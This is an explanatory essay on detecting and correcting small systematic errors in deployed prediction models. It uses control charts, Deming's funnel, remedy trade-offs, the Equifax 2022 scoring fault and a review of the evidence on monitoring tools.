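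The FDA has done more to speed up corrections. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. But it can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later retrain or adjust the model within the plan's limits without applying again.

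## What should be done once a small systematic error is found?

None of these rules sets out how to correct an error of 1%, so most of the response is up to the organisation. At the car firm, the CUSUM raises its alarm about 21 weeks after the overpayments began. By then the firm has overpaid by $210,000, holds 400 unsold cars, and estimates the error at 1.1%. It could immediately cut every offer by 1.1%, but the alarm may be false, the estimate is probably too high, and a cut might hide a fault that someone ought to repair.

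### From alarm to correction

NIST's *Remedial actions*, a guide for laboratories, recommends discarding the measurement and leaving the process alone when an alarm is caused by chance, a glitch in the set-up, or a recording error. The first two steps of a response are checks for these causes.

To rule out chance, the firm needs fresh data, as NIST advises laboratories to repeat a measurement. The 400 unsold cars are ideal because none contributed to the alarm. Appraising them all costs $20,000 and gives an average with a standard error of about 0.3%. Waiting for the cars to sell would save the fee but take eight weeks, during which a real error would cost another $80,000.

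The firm should also check the measurement itself. If the accounts department has begun to deduct a $200 transport fee from each resale price, for example, the chart would show a 1% overpayment even though the offers were right. Someone can find this in an hour by comparing a few invoices with the chart's data, so the firm may as well do this check first.

If the error is real, the firm looks for the affected segment and the date the error began. It compares the average error by fuel, age, region and software version to find the segment. The CUSUM gives a rough starting date, which the firm can compare with its list of releases, supplier updates and tax changes. The firm should date each error by the day of purchase, because using the day of sale would put the starting date eight weeks too late.

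The firm then estimates the loss. It cannot recover the $210,000 already lost, so only the $10,000 a week it stands to lose from now on should affect the decision. While the search for the cause continues, the firm can limit the damage by temporarily cutting offers by, say, half the estimated error. It then makes the permanent correction and checks it twice. On the day of the correction, an engineer reprices a stored set of cars to see whether the offers fell by the intended amount. Eight weeks later, the firm can begin to see from the first cars bought at the new prices whether the error has gone.

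### Why the first estimate is usually too large

An alarm is more likely when noise pushes in the same direction as the real error, so the data that trigger it tend to overstate the error. This is clearest with the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm for overpaying only when a weekly average exceeds 3.4%. A manager who based the correction on that week's average would cut offers by more than 3.4% to remove an error of 1%.

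More data reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. In the single test on 500 cars, a true error of 1% that passes is measured as 1.13% on average. A true error of 0.5% passes only if noise inflates it, and then it is measured as 0.92%, nearly twice its real size. The CUSUM has the same problem. If its sum reaches 5.1 by luck in only six weeks, the formula given earlier estimates the error at 1.5%, compared with 0.85% if it takes 20 weeks.

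Searching for the segment responsible for the error adds a further bias. If the firm divides its 400 appraised cars into ten equal segments, the worst one will look about 1.5 percentage points worse than the average by chance alone. The firm should therefore appraise more cars of that kind before it changes their prices. The average error across all 400 cars is a less biased guide to the size of the correction, because the firm did not select those cars for their errors.

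### Deming's funnel

A firm can also do harm by correcting too often. The Deming Institute describes an experiment that the statistician W. Edwards Deming used to show this. Someone drops marbles through a funnel, aiming at a target on a sheet of paper, and may move the funnel after each drop. Deming used the word "tampering" for adjusting a process without first studying why its results vary.

Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* describes the results of four rules for moving the funnel. Rule 1 keeps the funnel over the target, and the result is stable. Rule 2 moves it from its current position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction, and the result is stable but has a larger variance. Rule 3 makes the same correction but measures it from the target, and the result "explodes". Rule 4 puts the funnel wherever the last marble came to rest, and the marbles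 land further and further from the target. A model that a firm keeps retraining on its own past offers resembles rule 4, because each version starts from the errors of the one before.

Rule 2 is the most tempting, and a short calculation shows how much harm it does. Let *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on be the misses that would occur if the funnel stayed over the target. They are independent, with an average of zero and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation).

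- The first marble misses by *e*₁, so the funnel moves to −*e*₁.
- The second marble lands at *e*₂ − *e*₁. Moving the funnel back by that amount puts it at −*e*₂.
- The third marble lands at *e*₃ − *e*₂, and so on.

Each miss is now the difference between two independent errors. Their variances add, so the variance of a miss is 2σ², double what it was. This is why the Monday corrections described earlier would raise the car firm's weekly scatter from 1.13% to 1.6%.

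A gentler rule corrects only a fraction *λ* of each miss. If the funnel is at position *a*, it moves to

new position = *a* − *λ*(*a* + *e*) = (1 − *λ*)*a* − *λe*

After many rounds the variance of the position, *V*, stops changing, so it must satisfy

*V* = (1 − *λ*)²*V* + *λ*²σ², which gives *V* = σ² × *λ*/(2 − *λ*)

Each marble adds its own variance of σ², which brings the total to σ² × 2/(2 − *λ*). With *λ* = 1 the variance doubles, as before. With *λ* = 0.2 it is only 1.11 times as large, and the car firm's weekly scatter rises from 1.13% to 1.19%. However, the smaller adjustment corrects a real error more slowly. Each round leaves 80% of the error, so about 11% remains after ten rounds (0.8¹⁰).

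Whether to adjust depends on how long disturbances last. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that Deming's result seldom applies in the continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. The marble's last miss doesn't help predict the next one, whereas in many processes today's deviation will still be there tomorrow. Car prices are probably somewhere in between. If the right level wanders by about 0.25% a week on top of the noise, and results arrive immediately, it is best to correct about 0.2 of each observed error.

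For an error that has appeared once and stayed, *Deming's Funnel Problem* recommends the simpler procedure of dropping a number of marbles without touching the funnel, finding their average position, and adjusting once by that amount. The car firm can do this with its 400 appraisals. Adjustments of this kind do not reduce the scatter. The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* says that improving a stable process takes "fundamental change in the process", which for the car firm might mean recording dents and smells.

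### Late results make corrections overshoot

The player sees where each marble lands before dropping the next one, whereas the car firm waits eight weeks for each result. Suppose a 1% error begins in week 1 and the firm deducts 20% of each week's reported error from its offers. The first results arrive in week 9. Until week 16, the firm is selling only cars it bought before any correction, so each week's results show the full 1% and it cuts its offers by another 0.2%. These cuts eliminate the error by week 13, but the firm keeps making them until week 16.

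| Week of purchase | Error if the firm ignores its earlier cuts | Error if it allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | +1.0% |
| 9 | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 13 | 0.0% | +0.3% |
| 16 | −0.6% | +0.2% |
| 20 | −1.0% | +0.1% |
| 28 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 36 | +0.9% | 0.0% |

The offers swing between too high and too low for a very long time, even without noise. If the firm corrected each reported error in full, its offers would be 7% too low by week 16. Correcting about 5% or less of each reported error would avoid the swings, but half the error would remain after ten corrections.

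The firm can avoid most of this by restating old results. When a car sells, the firm compares the right price with what today's rule would offer for the same car, not with what it paid eight weeks ago. The last column shows the result. Restating works only if the firm knows what effect its cuts had. Chip makers have a similar difficulty, because they often can't measure one batch before they process the next. Good and Qin, in *On the stability of MIMO EWMA run-to-run controllers with metrology delay*, explain that a delay combined with an inaccurate model of the process can make this kind of correction loop unstable. At the car firm, lower offers also change which sellers accept, so the restated errors are only approximate. Making one correction and then waiting eight weeks is slower but harder to get wrong.

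### Which remedy for which fault?

Naveed and colleagues mention repairing data, changing settings, rolling back or retraining a model, restricting what the system may do, and changing its code. The table covers the remedies most likely to suit a small systematic error.

| Remedy | Fault it suits | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Offset: subtract a fixed amount from every output | The same error in every case | Makes correct segments wrong; remains after the cause has gone |
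| Recalibration: adjust outputs by a formula | An error that grows or shrinks with the prediction | Can correct the average and leave segments wrong; can hide a data fault |
| Retraining: fit the model again | A lasting change in what inputs mean for outcomes | Adds noise if data are few; can learn the fault itself |
| Rollback: restore the previous version | A bad release | Brings back old errors; may not fit the current data or software |
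| Tighter limits: cap offers or purchases | An unknown cause, or losses that could grow | Turns away good business |
| Human review: staff check some decisions | Rare, expensive cases where people know more than the model | Slow, costly, and nearly useless against a 1% error |
| Suspension: stop the system | Serious or spreading harm | Whatever replaces the system may be worse |

An offset is quick, but it can make a dashboard show no average error while the firm misprices every car. In the earlier example, the firm paid $400 too little for each of 20 petrol cars and $600 too much for each of 30 electric cars, an average overpayment of $200. If it subtracts $200 from every offer, the average error falls to zero, but it then underpays by $600 for each petrol car and still overpays by $400 for each electric one.

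Recalibration can correct an error that varies with price. If a model is right about $10,000 cars but overpays by $600 on cars it prices at $30,000, the formula 0.97 × model's price + $300 leaves the first price unchanged and lowers the second by $600. The firm has to estimate only two numbers. Neither an offset nor recalibration is suitable when the error comes from mileages arriving in kilometres, because the correction would itself become an error once someone repaired the data.

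Steyerberg and colleagues (2004) compared recalibration with retraining in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, and preferred simple updates to more extensive ones. They took a published model of deaths within 30 days of a heart attack and updated it for patients from another study, using samples that ranged from 200 patients, 14 of whom had died, to 10,000. They then tested each updated model on other patients. Retraining, which here meant re-estimating the individual coefficients, made sense only with fairly large samples. Even then, they recommended pulling the new coefficients part of the way back towards the recalibrated ones.

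Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Updating methods improved the performance of a clinical prediction model in new patients*, used data from 752 new patients to update a model that predicts severe pain after surgery, then tested the updated versions on 283 others. Simple recalibration aligned predicted risks with actual rates about as well as more extensive revisions did. No method made the model better at identifying which patients would have severe pain.

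Both studies moved a model to new patients instead of following one as it drifted, and both models were small by current standards. But the reason for the result applies widely, since every number a team re-estimates picks up noise from the data. In a linear model of car prices, this noise typically adds an error of about 8% × √(numbers estimated ÷ cars). With 400 cars, estimating an offset adds 0.4%, while estimating 20 new coefficients adds 1.8%, which is more than the error the firm wanted to remove. The firm should retrain only if it has several thousand recent results or clear evidence that an input now means something different, as with the charge on older diesels.

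Rollback is the natural choice when the error's start date matches a release and the old version is still known to work. It can go badly if engineers are unsure which version caused the fault, as Knight Capital's engineers were.

### Does the repair pay for itself?

Say the firm can retrain and test its pricing model for $60,000. Retraining pays if

chance that the error is real × weekly loss × weeks it would otherwise last > cost of the repair

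The chance that an alarm is real depends on how often real faults occur. The CUSUM gives a false alarm once in 465 weeks, or 0.11 a year. About nine alarms in ten are real if the firm has one real fault a year, but only about half are if it has one every ten years.

| Chance that the error is real | Weeks to recover $60,000, error of 1% | Weeks to recover $60,000, error of 0.28% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 24 |
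| 50% | 12 | 43 |
| 20% | 30 | 107 |

With a 90% chance, the firm should pay for the repair if it expects the error to last more than seven weeks, so it should wait if the cause is a rival's month-long sale. An offset takes perhaps a day's work and removes the average error at once. Retraining is then worthwhile only if correcting the remaining error, such as the difference between petrol and electric cars, would save more than retraining costs.

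The firm can use the same reasoning to decide whether to check an alarm before retraining. If it retrains on every alarm, each false one wastes $60,000. Appraisals that cost $20,000 and almost settle whether the alarm is real are therefore worth buying when the chance of a false alarm is more than about one in three, assuming they take only a few days. At one in ten, they cost more than they save, so they are worth buying only if the firm also needs them to find the segment.

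A mistaken cut in offers can make the firm money at sellers' expense. If offers were already correct and the firm cuts them by $200, the acceptance rate falls from 50% to 47.5% on the earlier assumptions. The firm loses two or three cars a week and about $2,500 of profit, but it saves about $9,500 on the cars it still buys. It comes out ahead, at least until sellers learn to go elsewhere. A firm that counted only its own money would therefore cut offers on the slightest suspicion that they were too high and be slow to raise them again.

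### When the error falls on one group

The calculation is a worse guide when the people who pay for the error have no say in the decision. Suppose the bank that makes 10,000 loans a year of $10,000 each has a model that overestimates default risk by one percentage point for only 500 borrowers, all from one ethnic group. Each pays about $100 too much in the first year. By the formula above, the bank should never fix the error, because the overcharges total $50,000, less than the $60,000 repair, and the bank collects the money.

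An error can have little effect on a company's finances and still harm consumers, so a threshold based on those finances is no guide to the harm. After Equifax's scoring error of 2022, its chief executive told an investor conference that the expected impact was "quite small, not something that is meaningful to Equifax". Equifax (2022) later explained that he was talking about the company's finances and that it took the effect on consumers very seriously. In August 2022, the Office of Senator Warren (2022) and two other members of Congress asked Equifax whether the errors had fallen disproportionately on groups such as Black, Hispanic, low-income or rural borrowers.

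With ordinary statistical limits, the bank would also notice an error sooner if it affected the majority. If the true default rate is 5%, a one-point error across the other 9,500 borrowers would be about 4.5 standard errors after a year of results, enough for the bank to notice. The same error among the 500 would be about one standard error and would look like noise. The bank would need more than eight years of such loans for it to reach three standard errors.

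So a lender needs a second threshold that is based on harm per person and accepts weaker evidence. It might open an investigation whenever a group's average predicted risk is at least half a point too high, whatever the total in dollars. For a group of 500, chance alone would trigger this in about three years out of ten. That is a high rate of false alarms, but an alarm only starts an investigation. The lender can often resolve it without waiting for defaults, by checking the group's data for faults or comparing the model's outputs before and after a release. The half-point threshold is a judgement about fairness, so the model team shouldn't set it alone.

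### Who may act, and by when?

The people closest to the fault should be free to take small steps that are easy to undo. The lead engineer can restore last week's version, and the head buyer can order appraisals or pause a segment within the dashboard's limits. If the firm would have bought 30 electric cars in a week at a profit of $1,000 each, pausing those purchases by mistake costs it up to $30,000 that week, so the head buyer can reasonably order a pause of a few days herself, but not one of a month. The firm must also accept that some pauses will prove unnecessary, because if it blames her for the first one, she probably won't order another.

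Some errors should go to the sponsor whatever their size. These include errors that harm customers or fall on a particular group, because the operating team has no authority to promise refunds. They also include errors whose cause the alert's owner doesn't control, such as a supplier's update or an amount that managers have added to the model's prices. If the sponsor ordered that addition, the independent reviewers should also tell the board. Restarting a system should require more evidence than stopping it, and a second person should agree to the restart.

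If nobody answers an alert, the error continues as if someone had decided to leave it, but nobody has to defend that decision. Every two weeks without an answer costs the car firm $20,000. A deadline solves this only if missing it triggers an action. When the deadline passes, the alert might first go to the sponsor. If the sponsor hasn't decided within another week, the software could cut offers by half the estimated error until somebody does. With an estimate of 1.1%, this would remove more than half of a true 1% error. If the alarm was false, offers would be about $110 too low until someone reversed the cut. The sponsor should approve this default before the first alert.

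For a bank, the automatic step would need more care because changing a credit model can shift harm from one group of applicants to another. The step might be to send borderline refusals to a loan officer until someone decides what to do. Human review is a poor way to find a small error, but the loan officer would already know about this one and its likely size.

### What is owed for past decisions

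The car firm can't reasonably ask past sellers to return $200 each, but it might owe something, at least in fairness, to the petrol-car owners it underpaid. A lender that has overcharged people or refused them loans has a more urgent problem, and the Equifax case shows how slowly it can be resolved.

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code on one of its scoring servers on 17 March 2022. Some calculations, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, then used a fixed date instead of the current one. The fault lasted 22 days, until 8 April. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

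The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* says Equifax discovered the error in March, so within two weeks. The company took at least six more days to fix part of the problem and much longer to tell people. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) cites an anonymous industry source for the date when lenders first heard.

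| Date in 2022 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Faulty code goes live | CFPB |
| By 31 March | Equifax discovers the error | Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General |
| 6 April | Partial fix | Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General |
| 8 April | Full fix | CFPB; Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General |
| About 20 May | Equifax first notifies lenders | National Mortgage Professional |
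| 27 May | Equifax confirms the error to a trade publication | National Mortgage Professional |
| 2 August | Statement on Equifax's website | Equifax |

Lenders therefore waited about six weeks after the full fix, and the website statement came 116 days after the fix, a delay more than five times as long as the fault had lasted. Two days after the statement, Equifax had still not alerted the affected consumers, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

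The number of people affected depends on what one counts. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a law firm's summary of the consumers' lawsuit, reports that about four million people had an incorrect score or underlying figure. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 had a score shift of 25 points or more. The CFPB's figure of 139,000 covers only scores that fell by that much, so the difference is probably mostly scores that were too high. The settlement covers changes in either direction, although DiCello Levitt's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting*, from the consumers' lawyers, describes lowered scores for about four million people.

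Equifax could count these people because it could repeat the calculation. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis that compared the faulty scores with simulated corrected ones. Any organisation that stores its inputs and model versions can do the same. It can then sort people into three groups: those who would have received a different decision, those who would have paid a different price, and those for whom nothing would have changed.

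Equifax had the scores but did not know what lenders had done with them, and the lenders did not know which scores were wrong, so they would have had to combine their records to notify affected borrowers directly. Equifax advised borrowers to contact their lender if a decision might have been affected, but this was of limited use because borrowers had not been told whether their scores were wrong and could not find out for themselves.

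Equifax offered to repay lenders that corrected the rates of overcharged borrowers. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General reports that dozens of lenders and insurers gave customers a remedy and claimed the cost back, and that requests were open until the end of 2024. This approach reaches the right people if the lender takes part, and borrowers don't have to prove anything. It does less for someone who gave up on a loan. Some lenders reportedly let rejected applicants apply again, but interest rates had risen by then. A fair reconsideration would have used the rates at the time of the original application.

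The lawsuit led to a $100 million fund, which a judge provisionally approved on 17 August 2026, with a final hearing set for 22 January 2027. Equifax denies any violation. The fund comes to $25 for each of the four million people before legal costs, but only those who submit a valid claim form will share it. Each would get the same amount, whether they lost a mortgage or their score moved by one point. Automatic payments based on the 2022 analysis could have reached more people and varied with the size of the error, though not with what each lender did with the score.

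Regulators also asked for changes to the process behind the fault. Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025) reports that the company agreed to update its rules for changing code and to improve training. Correcting the code may leave wrong data behind. In March 2022 a separate fault at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. The company fixed that fault on 12 April. According to the CFPB, it was removing duplicates until at least November and found 10,000 more in the process, some of which could date back to January 2020.

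## Does monitoring catch failures in time?

Equifax discovered its scoring error within two weeks, but lenders first heard about it about seven weeks later. Whether the company caught the error in time depends on whether one measures to the discovery or to when lenders learned of it. A useful definition of "in time" is that the alarm comes before the loss passes an amount stated in advance, and early enough for someone to act.

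Suppose the car firm decides that no single pricing fault should cost it more than $250,000. A 1% overpayment costs $10,000 a week, so the firm has 25 weeks for detection, notice and correction. Detection lasts until a chart raises an alarm, notice until a person has read the alarm and taken it seriously, and correction until the offers are right again. If notice takes one week and correction takes two, the alarm has to come by week 22. The first resale results arrive eight weeks after the fault begins, so the chart has 14 weeks of results in which to detect it.

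The CUSUM's average wait of 13 weeks is just short enough, but the wait varies, and the alarm comes within 14 weeks in only about two cases out of three. A Shewhart chart raises the alarm within 14 weeks in about one case in five. To be 90% sure of an alarm from the CUSUM, the firm would need about 22 weeks of results and would have to tolerate a loss of $330,000. A definition of "in time" therefore needs a probability as well as an amount of loss.

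Monitoring can succeed at one stage and still fail overall. Knight Capital's system sent its first warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but nobody acted on it. A study that measured only how soon a warning appeared would have counted that as a success.

### How much monitoring has anyone tested?

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources. Of these, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, and the other 16 report on practices and difficulties. The table divides the 78 by the evidence they offer. Grey literature here means websites, company reports and papers that have not been peer reviewed.

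| Evidence offered | Academic sources | Grey literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Most of the 45 sources are websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Coralogix claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and Superwise claims to have monitored over 10 billion model outputs. Even if accurate, these figures don't measure how many faults the tools catch. Sentry's claim that incidents are resolved 20–30% faster is more relevant, but the review found no formal evaluation to support it.

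Laboratory research does not explain the shortage of live tests, because the review excluded approaches that had only been tried on simulated data and had no link to practice. It included only approaches that practitioners had built or used, or that had evidence of a real deployment. The review may have missed some live evaluations, since it searched only the first 200 Google results and excluded sources whose terms restrict research use. Nirujan and colleagues similarly found that many of their 44 studies propose designs or prototypes, while fewer test them in realistic production or over long periods.

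Even the sources that include an evaluation mostly report a monitor's accuracy, its speed, or how well it describes the data. Few examine what staff did with the alerts or what the business gained. Naveed and colleagues recommend that future studies also report the detection delay, the share of alerts that are real, how well the response worked, and the human effort involved.

### The live evaluations

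Industry teams carried out six of the nine live evaluations and academic teams three. The review cites four as examples: a framework for deploying models in public policy (2018), a platform for checking data (2020), a system for monitoring models at LinkedIn (2023), and Anthropic's test of classifiers that defend a language model against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round its safety rules (2025). These differ so much that an average over them would mean little. Blocking jailbreaks, for example, is a different task from noticing that prices have become 1% too high.

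The LinkedIn system is the closest of the four to drift monitoring. *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system had monitored most of the company's production models for over a year. The result is older, but it is useful because it shows how much even a good live evaluation leaves unanswered.

AlerTiger calculates daily statistics for each model, such as the average of every input, the share of missing values, and the average output. It uses the previous 14 or 28 days to forecast today's value and a range that should contain it 95% of the time. It leaves out the latest three days so that a new fault doesn't immediately affect the forecast. If today's value is outside the range, a second step uses examples labelled by model owners to estimate the probability that something is wrong. The system sends each model's owners one email with the combined findings for that model.

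The test covered more than 1,000 models and over 10,000 series of daily statistics, which included 18 periods with a known problem. AlerTiger found all 18, and 47% of its alarms were real. This suggests it raised about 38 alarms, 20 of them false, which is few for so many models. Five other forecasting methods found between 88% and 100% of the problems, and 43% to 45% of their alarms were real. With only 18 problems, finding one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by almost six percentage points, so AlerTiger's lead in accuracy is too small to mean much. Its speed advantage was clearer, since it took 35 minutes of computing and the others took an hour and a half or more.

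A perfect score on 18 problems is also compatible with a true detection rate of only about 82%. A bigger difficulty is that a period counted as a problem only if the model's owners had identified worrying behaviour or had acted to find or fix a fault. Missing a fault that nobody noticed therefore could not lower AlerTiger's score. If the owners had learned of some problems from AlerTiger's own alerts, the score would also be partly circular.

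The scoring says little about speed of detection. An alarm counted as correct if it overlapped the problem period at all, so an alarm on the last day earned as much as one on the first. (Periods longer than a week were split into parts of at most seven days, which limits this somewhat.)

AlerTiger was designed for larger faults than the car firm's. In normal use, one filter drops any deviation smaller than 1.3 times the width of the forecast range, which is about five standard deviations if the values follow a bell curve. The car firm buys about seven cars a day, so its daily average error has a standard deviation of 3%. The average would have to move by about 15% to pass this filter, and a second filter requires at least two abnormal days. A broken data feed might well cause a shift that large and that long.

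The baseline in LinkedIn's system also moves. If the forecast is close to an average of the earlier days, an error that grows by 0.02% a week will never exceed the forecast by more than about 0.05%, or $9 a car. LinkedIn has good reasons for this design, since many of its models are short-lived and too many emails would tire their owners. But a firm that used only such a system would have almost no protection against an error that grows slowly.

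Xu and colleagues say that fixing several faults that AlerTiger found led to significant business gains, and that model owners responded more often once the alert emails included charts and explanations. Both claims are encouraging, but neither comes with a figure, and it would take a comparison with unmonitored models to show how much of the gain was due to the alerts.

### Evidence from large technology companies

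*Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper by Breck and colleagues, reports that hundreds of product teams used Google's data-checking system to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day. This wide use shows that many teams thought such checks worth having.

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested data checks at a large technology company in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*. They found that alerts based on how far a distribution has moved give too many false alarms, especially when a data set has many inputs, and they note that Breck and colleagues had found the same. Many methods also compare the newest data only with the previous batch or with a single summary of the past. Shankar and colleagues point out that these methods will raise an alarm every Black Friday.

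On average, their own method raised the share of alerts that were real to 2.1 times that of an earlier method. If one alert in five had been real before, about two in five would be real afterwards, so staff would still spend most of their time on false alarms. The improvement is useful, but it applies to faults in data and would not help when a given car's value changes.

The evidence for some widely available products comes mainly from controlled tests. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that Amazon's cloud customers can use to monitor their own models. One experiment used a public data set in which the rate of favourable outcomes differed by about 20 percentage points between two groups. The monitor had to raise an alarm when the difference was outside an allowed range, and the researchers repeated the test 100 times for each sample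 size.

When the rule allowed no difference, a sample of about 200 cases gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, and a sample of about 2,000 was almost always right. This is a sound test of the calculation, but it used a very large gap of 20 points. By the usual square-root rule, detecting a one-point gap equally reliably would take about 400 times as many cases, or some 80,000, and a small lender would need years to make that many loans.

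Nigenda and colleagues also compared retraining a model at regular intervals with retraining it when its error rose. The second approach gave much better accuracy for the same number of retrainings, but in an artificial environment where the model drifted by design. The error was available there to trigger retraining, so a firm whose results arrive eight weeks or a year late would see a smaller benefit.

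### Hospitals

Andersen and colleagues reviewed methods for monitoring clinical AI in 2024 and, according to Naveed and colleagues, highlighted how little empirical evidence and practical guidance there was on monitoring performance.

The nurses in Michigan quickly noticed the extra sepsis alerts because each one interrupted their work. If the program had instead begun to miss more patients, no interruption would have alerted them to the problem.

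Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients a month and the program's detection rate falls from 60% to 57%. The program then misses 43 patients a month instead of 40, while chance alone moves the number by about five either way. A CUSUM on the monthly rate would take about two years to raise an alarm, and in that time the program would miss roughly 75 additional patients. Pooling data from ten similar hospitals would shorten the wait to about five months if the fault affected all of them.

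Tracking patient data instead of outcomes would be faster, but it could set off needless alarms. Nguyen and colleagues found that patients can change without harming the model's performance.

### Who finds the failures?

Many well-known failures were found because people complained or asked questions. Nurses reported problems with the sepsis alerts, users reported Anthropic's faults, and staff at Zillow noticed that too many owners were accepting its offers. These cases alone don't show that monitoring rarely finds failures first.

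Public cases are a biased sample, however. A company that corrects a fault after two days has little reason to announce it, whereas a fault that lasts for months may lead to complaints, press reports and lawsuits. The following invented figures show how strong the effect can be, assuming that 5% of the faults monitoring finds early become public, and 75% of the faults that people find later.

| | Monitoring works well | Monitoring works badly |
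|---|---|---|
| Faults in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Found first by monitoring | 80 | 20 |
| Found first by people | 20 | 80 |
| Public cases found by monitoring | 4 | 1 |
| Public cases found by people | 15 | 60 |
| Share of public cases found by people | 79% | 98% |

Judging by the public record, people seem to find nearly every fault in both columns. They would have found about 16 of 20 public cases in the first column and about 20 of 20 in the second, a small difference even though the two situations are very different. The number of public cases is a better clue, but only if one knows the total number of faults.

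A fair count would have to start with a log, kept inside each organisation, of every confirmed fault, however small. Each entry would give the date the fault began, the date somebody first suspected it, and who that was. Organisations would need a rule for deciding whom to name, because several people may have a claim. Users were the first to suspect Anthropic's faults of 2025, for example, but engineers were the first to diagnose them.

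Even a complete log leaves out faults that nobody has found. As a partial remedy, Naveed and colleagues suggest sampling both flagged and unflagged cases and later comparing them with true outcomes or an expert's judgement. If the car firm appraised 500 cars from periods without an alarm and found that it had overpaid by an average of 1%, it would know its monitoring had missed something.

### Does a quiet chart reassure too much?

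Critics can argue that poor monitoring is worse than none. A manager without a dashboard knows she can't be sure the prices are right, but she may stop asking if she has a dashboard that shows no problems. The buyers may also keep their doubts to themselves because the chart seems to show that the prices are right.

A firm can calculate how much reassurance to take from a chart that has raised no alarm. Suppose the car firm believes there is a 20% chance that its model has overpaid by 1% from the start, and then 26 weeks of resale results produce no alarm. With a Shewhart chart, the chance of this error falls only to about 15%, because the chart would probably have raised no alarm even if the model were overpaying. With a CUSUM chart, it falls to less than 2%. The objection is therefore right about the Shewhart chart but mostly wrong about the CUSUM.

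The charts show little about the last eight weeks, because the firm has not yet sold the cars from that period. They also don't show errors on petrol and electric cars that cancel each other out.

Defenders of monitoring can reasonably argue that published evidence is lacking because successes are dull. A fault that cost $5,000 before somebody fixed it makes a poor research paper, and publishing it might alarm customers. This would explain why firms that use monitoring say little about it. It is a weaker explanation for firms that sell monitoring, because a measured success would be excellent advertising, though some may lack their customers' permission to publish such results. Still, 42 sources from the grey literature present tools without a formal evaluation, so reluctance to publish successes seems unlikely to be the main reason.

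In any case, a firm can't use unpublished successes to judge how much to rely on its own chart. It would be more useful to print next to each chart the smallest error that monitoring would probably have detected. For the car firm's 13-week total, with a test at the 5% level, an error has to be about 1% to have a 90% chance of being detected. A sponsor who reads "no error found; errors under 1% could easily be missed" will draw a more sensible conclusion than one who sees a green light.

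### A test with inserted errors

In most studies of real faults, nobody knows exactly when the fault began or how many others went unnoticed. An organisation can avoid this problem by creating the faults itself, which engineers call fault injection. Naveed and colleagues want fault injection to become a central part of how researchers evaluate monitoring. Their examples include corrupted data, failing servers and several faults at once, most of which are larger than a small systematic error.

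The car firm could run a shadow copy of its system that receives the same cars but sends no offers to sellers. An engineer would raise the shadow offers by 0.5%, 1% or 2% from a randomly chosen date and calculate what the errors would have been. The first stage needs no human participants. In an afternoon, the firm can replay its past data with hundreds of starting dates and record how long the chart takes to flag the change each time.

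For the CUSUM, theory predicts roughly the following averages, including the eight-week wait for resale results.

| Inserted error | Weeks to an alarm | Cost per week | Overpaid by then, in a real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57 | $5,000 | $285,000 |
| 1% | 21 | $10,000 | $210,000 |
| 2% | 13 | $20,000 | $260,000 |

The losses are similar because a smaller error takes longer to find but costs less each week. If finding the error in the replay takes much longer than the table's estimate, the firm's real data are probably noisier than it assumed, or its weekly errors are not independent. The replay should also include an error on electric cars only and one that grows by 0.02% a week, since a sudden error on every car is among the easiest to find.

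The second and third stages need people. The firm sends the resulting alarms to its staff as if they were real, and measures how long they take to record that an alarm needs attention and how long they take to choose the right correction. The firm varies who receives the alarm first, which could be the operating team, the model team, both teams or the sponsor. It should assign alarms to these groups at random, because otherwise the model team might get all the coding faults and look faster than it is.

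Some of the alarms in the test should be false. Otherwise, a team could get a perfect score by cutting offers every time. The test should count a needless cut as a mistake and record the hours staff spend on each alarm.

If the head buyer responds to a test's invented error by cutting real offers, sellers lose money. A small group who know about the test should therefore intercept every decision before it reaches the live system, and make sure the test doesn't distract staff from a real alarm. The firm should tell staff in advance that some alarms will be tests, without saying which. The warning may make them more attentive than usual, so the measured times are likely to be too short.

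Staff may also recognize the test. A careful buyer who compares the shadow chart with real invoices will find that they don't match, and may rightly decide that the alarm is false. The engineers can prepare matching test invoices, but then they have to keep these out of the accounts. In a simpler version, each team gets a copy of an old quarter's data with an error added and says what it would do. This is safer and cheaper, but it measures how well people investigate, not whether they open the email.

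A single firm would struggle to get enough data on its staff. Suppose alarms sent to the operating team take 14 days on average to lead to the right correction, and those sent to both teams take seven. If the standard deviation is about as large as the average, as it often is for such delays, the test needs about 33 alarms for each audience to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The car firm could hardly send its staff 66 invented alarms a year without teaching them to ignore real ones.

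A company with 1,000 models could run this test, since each model's owners would see an invented alarm only once in several years. Smaller firms could pool their results if they agreed on the sizes of the errors and on when to start and stop timing. They would also have to agree to publish the results whatever they were, because otherwise the firms whose staff ignored the alarms would be the least likely to report theirs.
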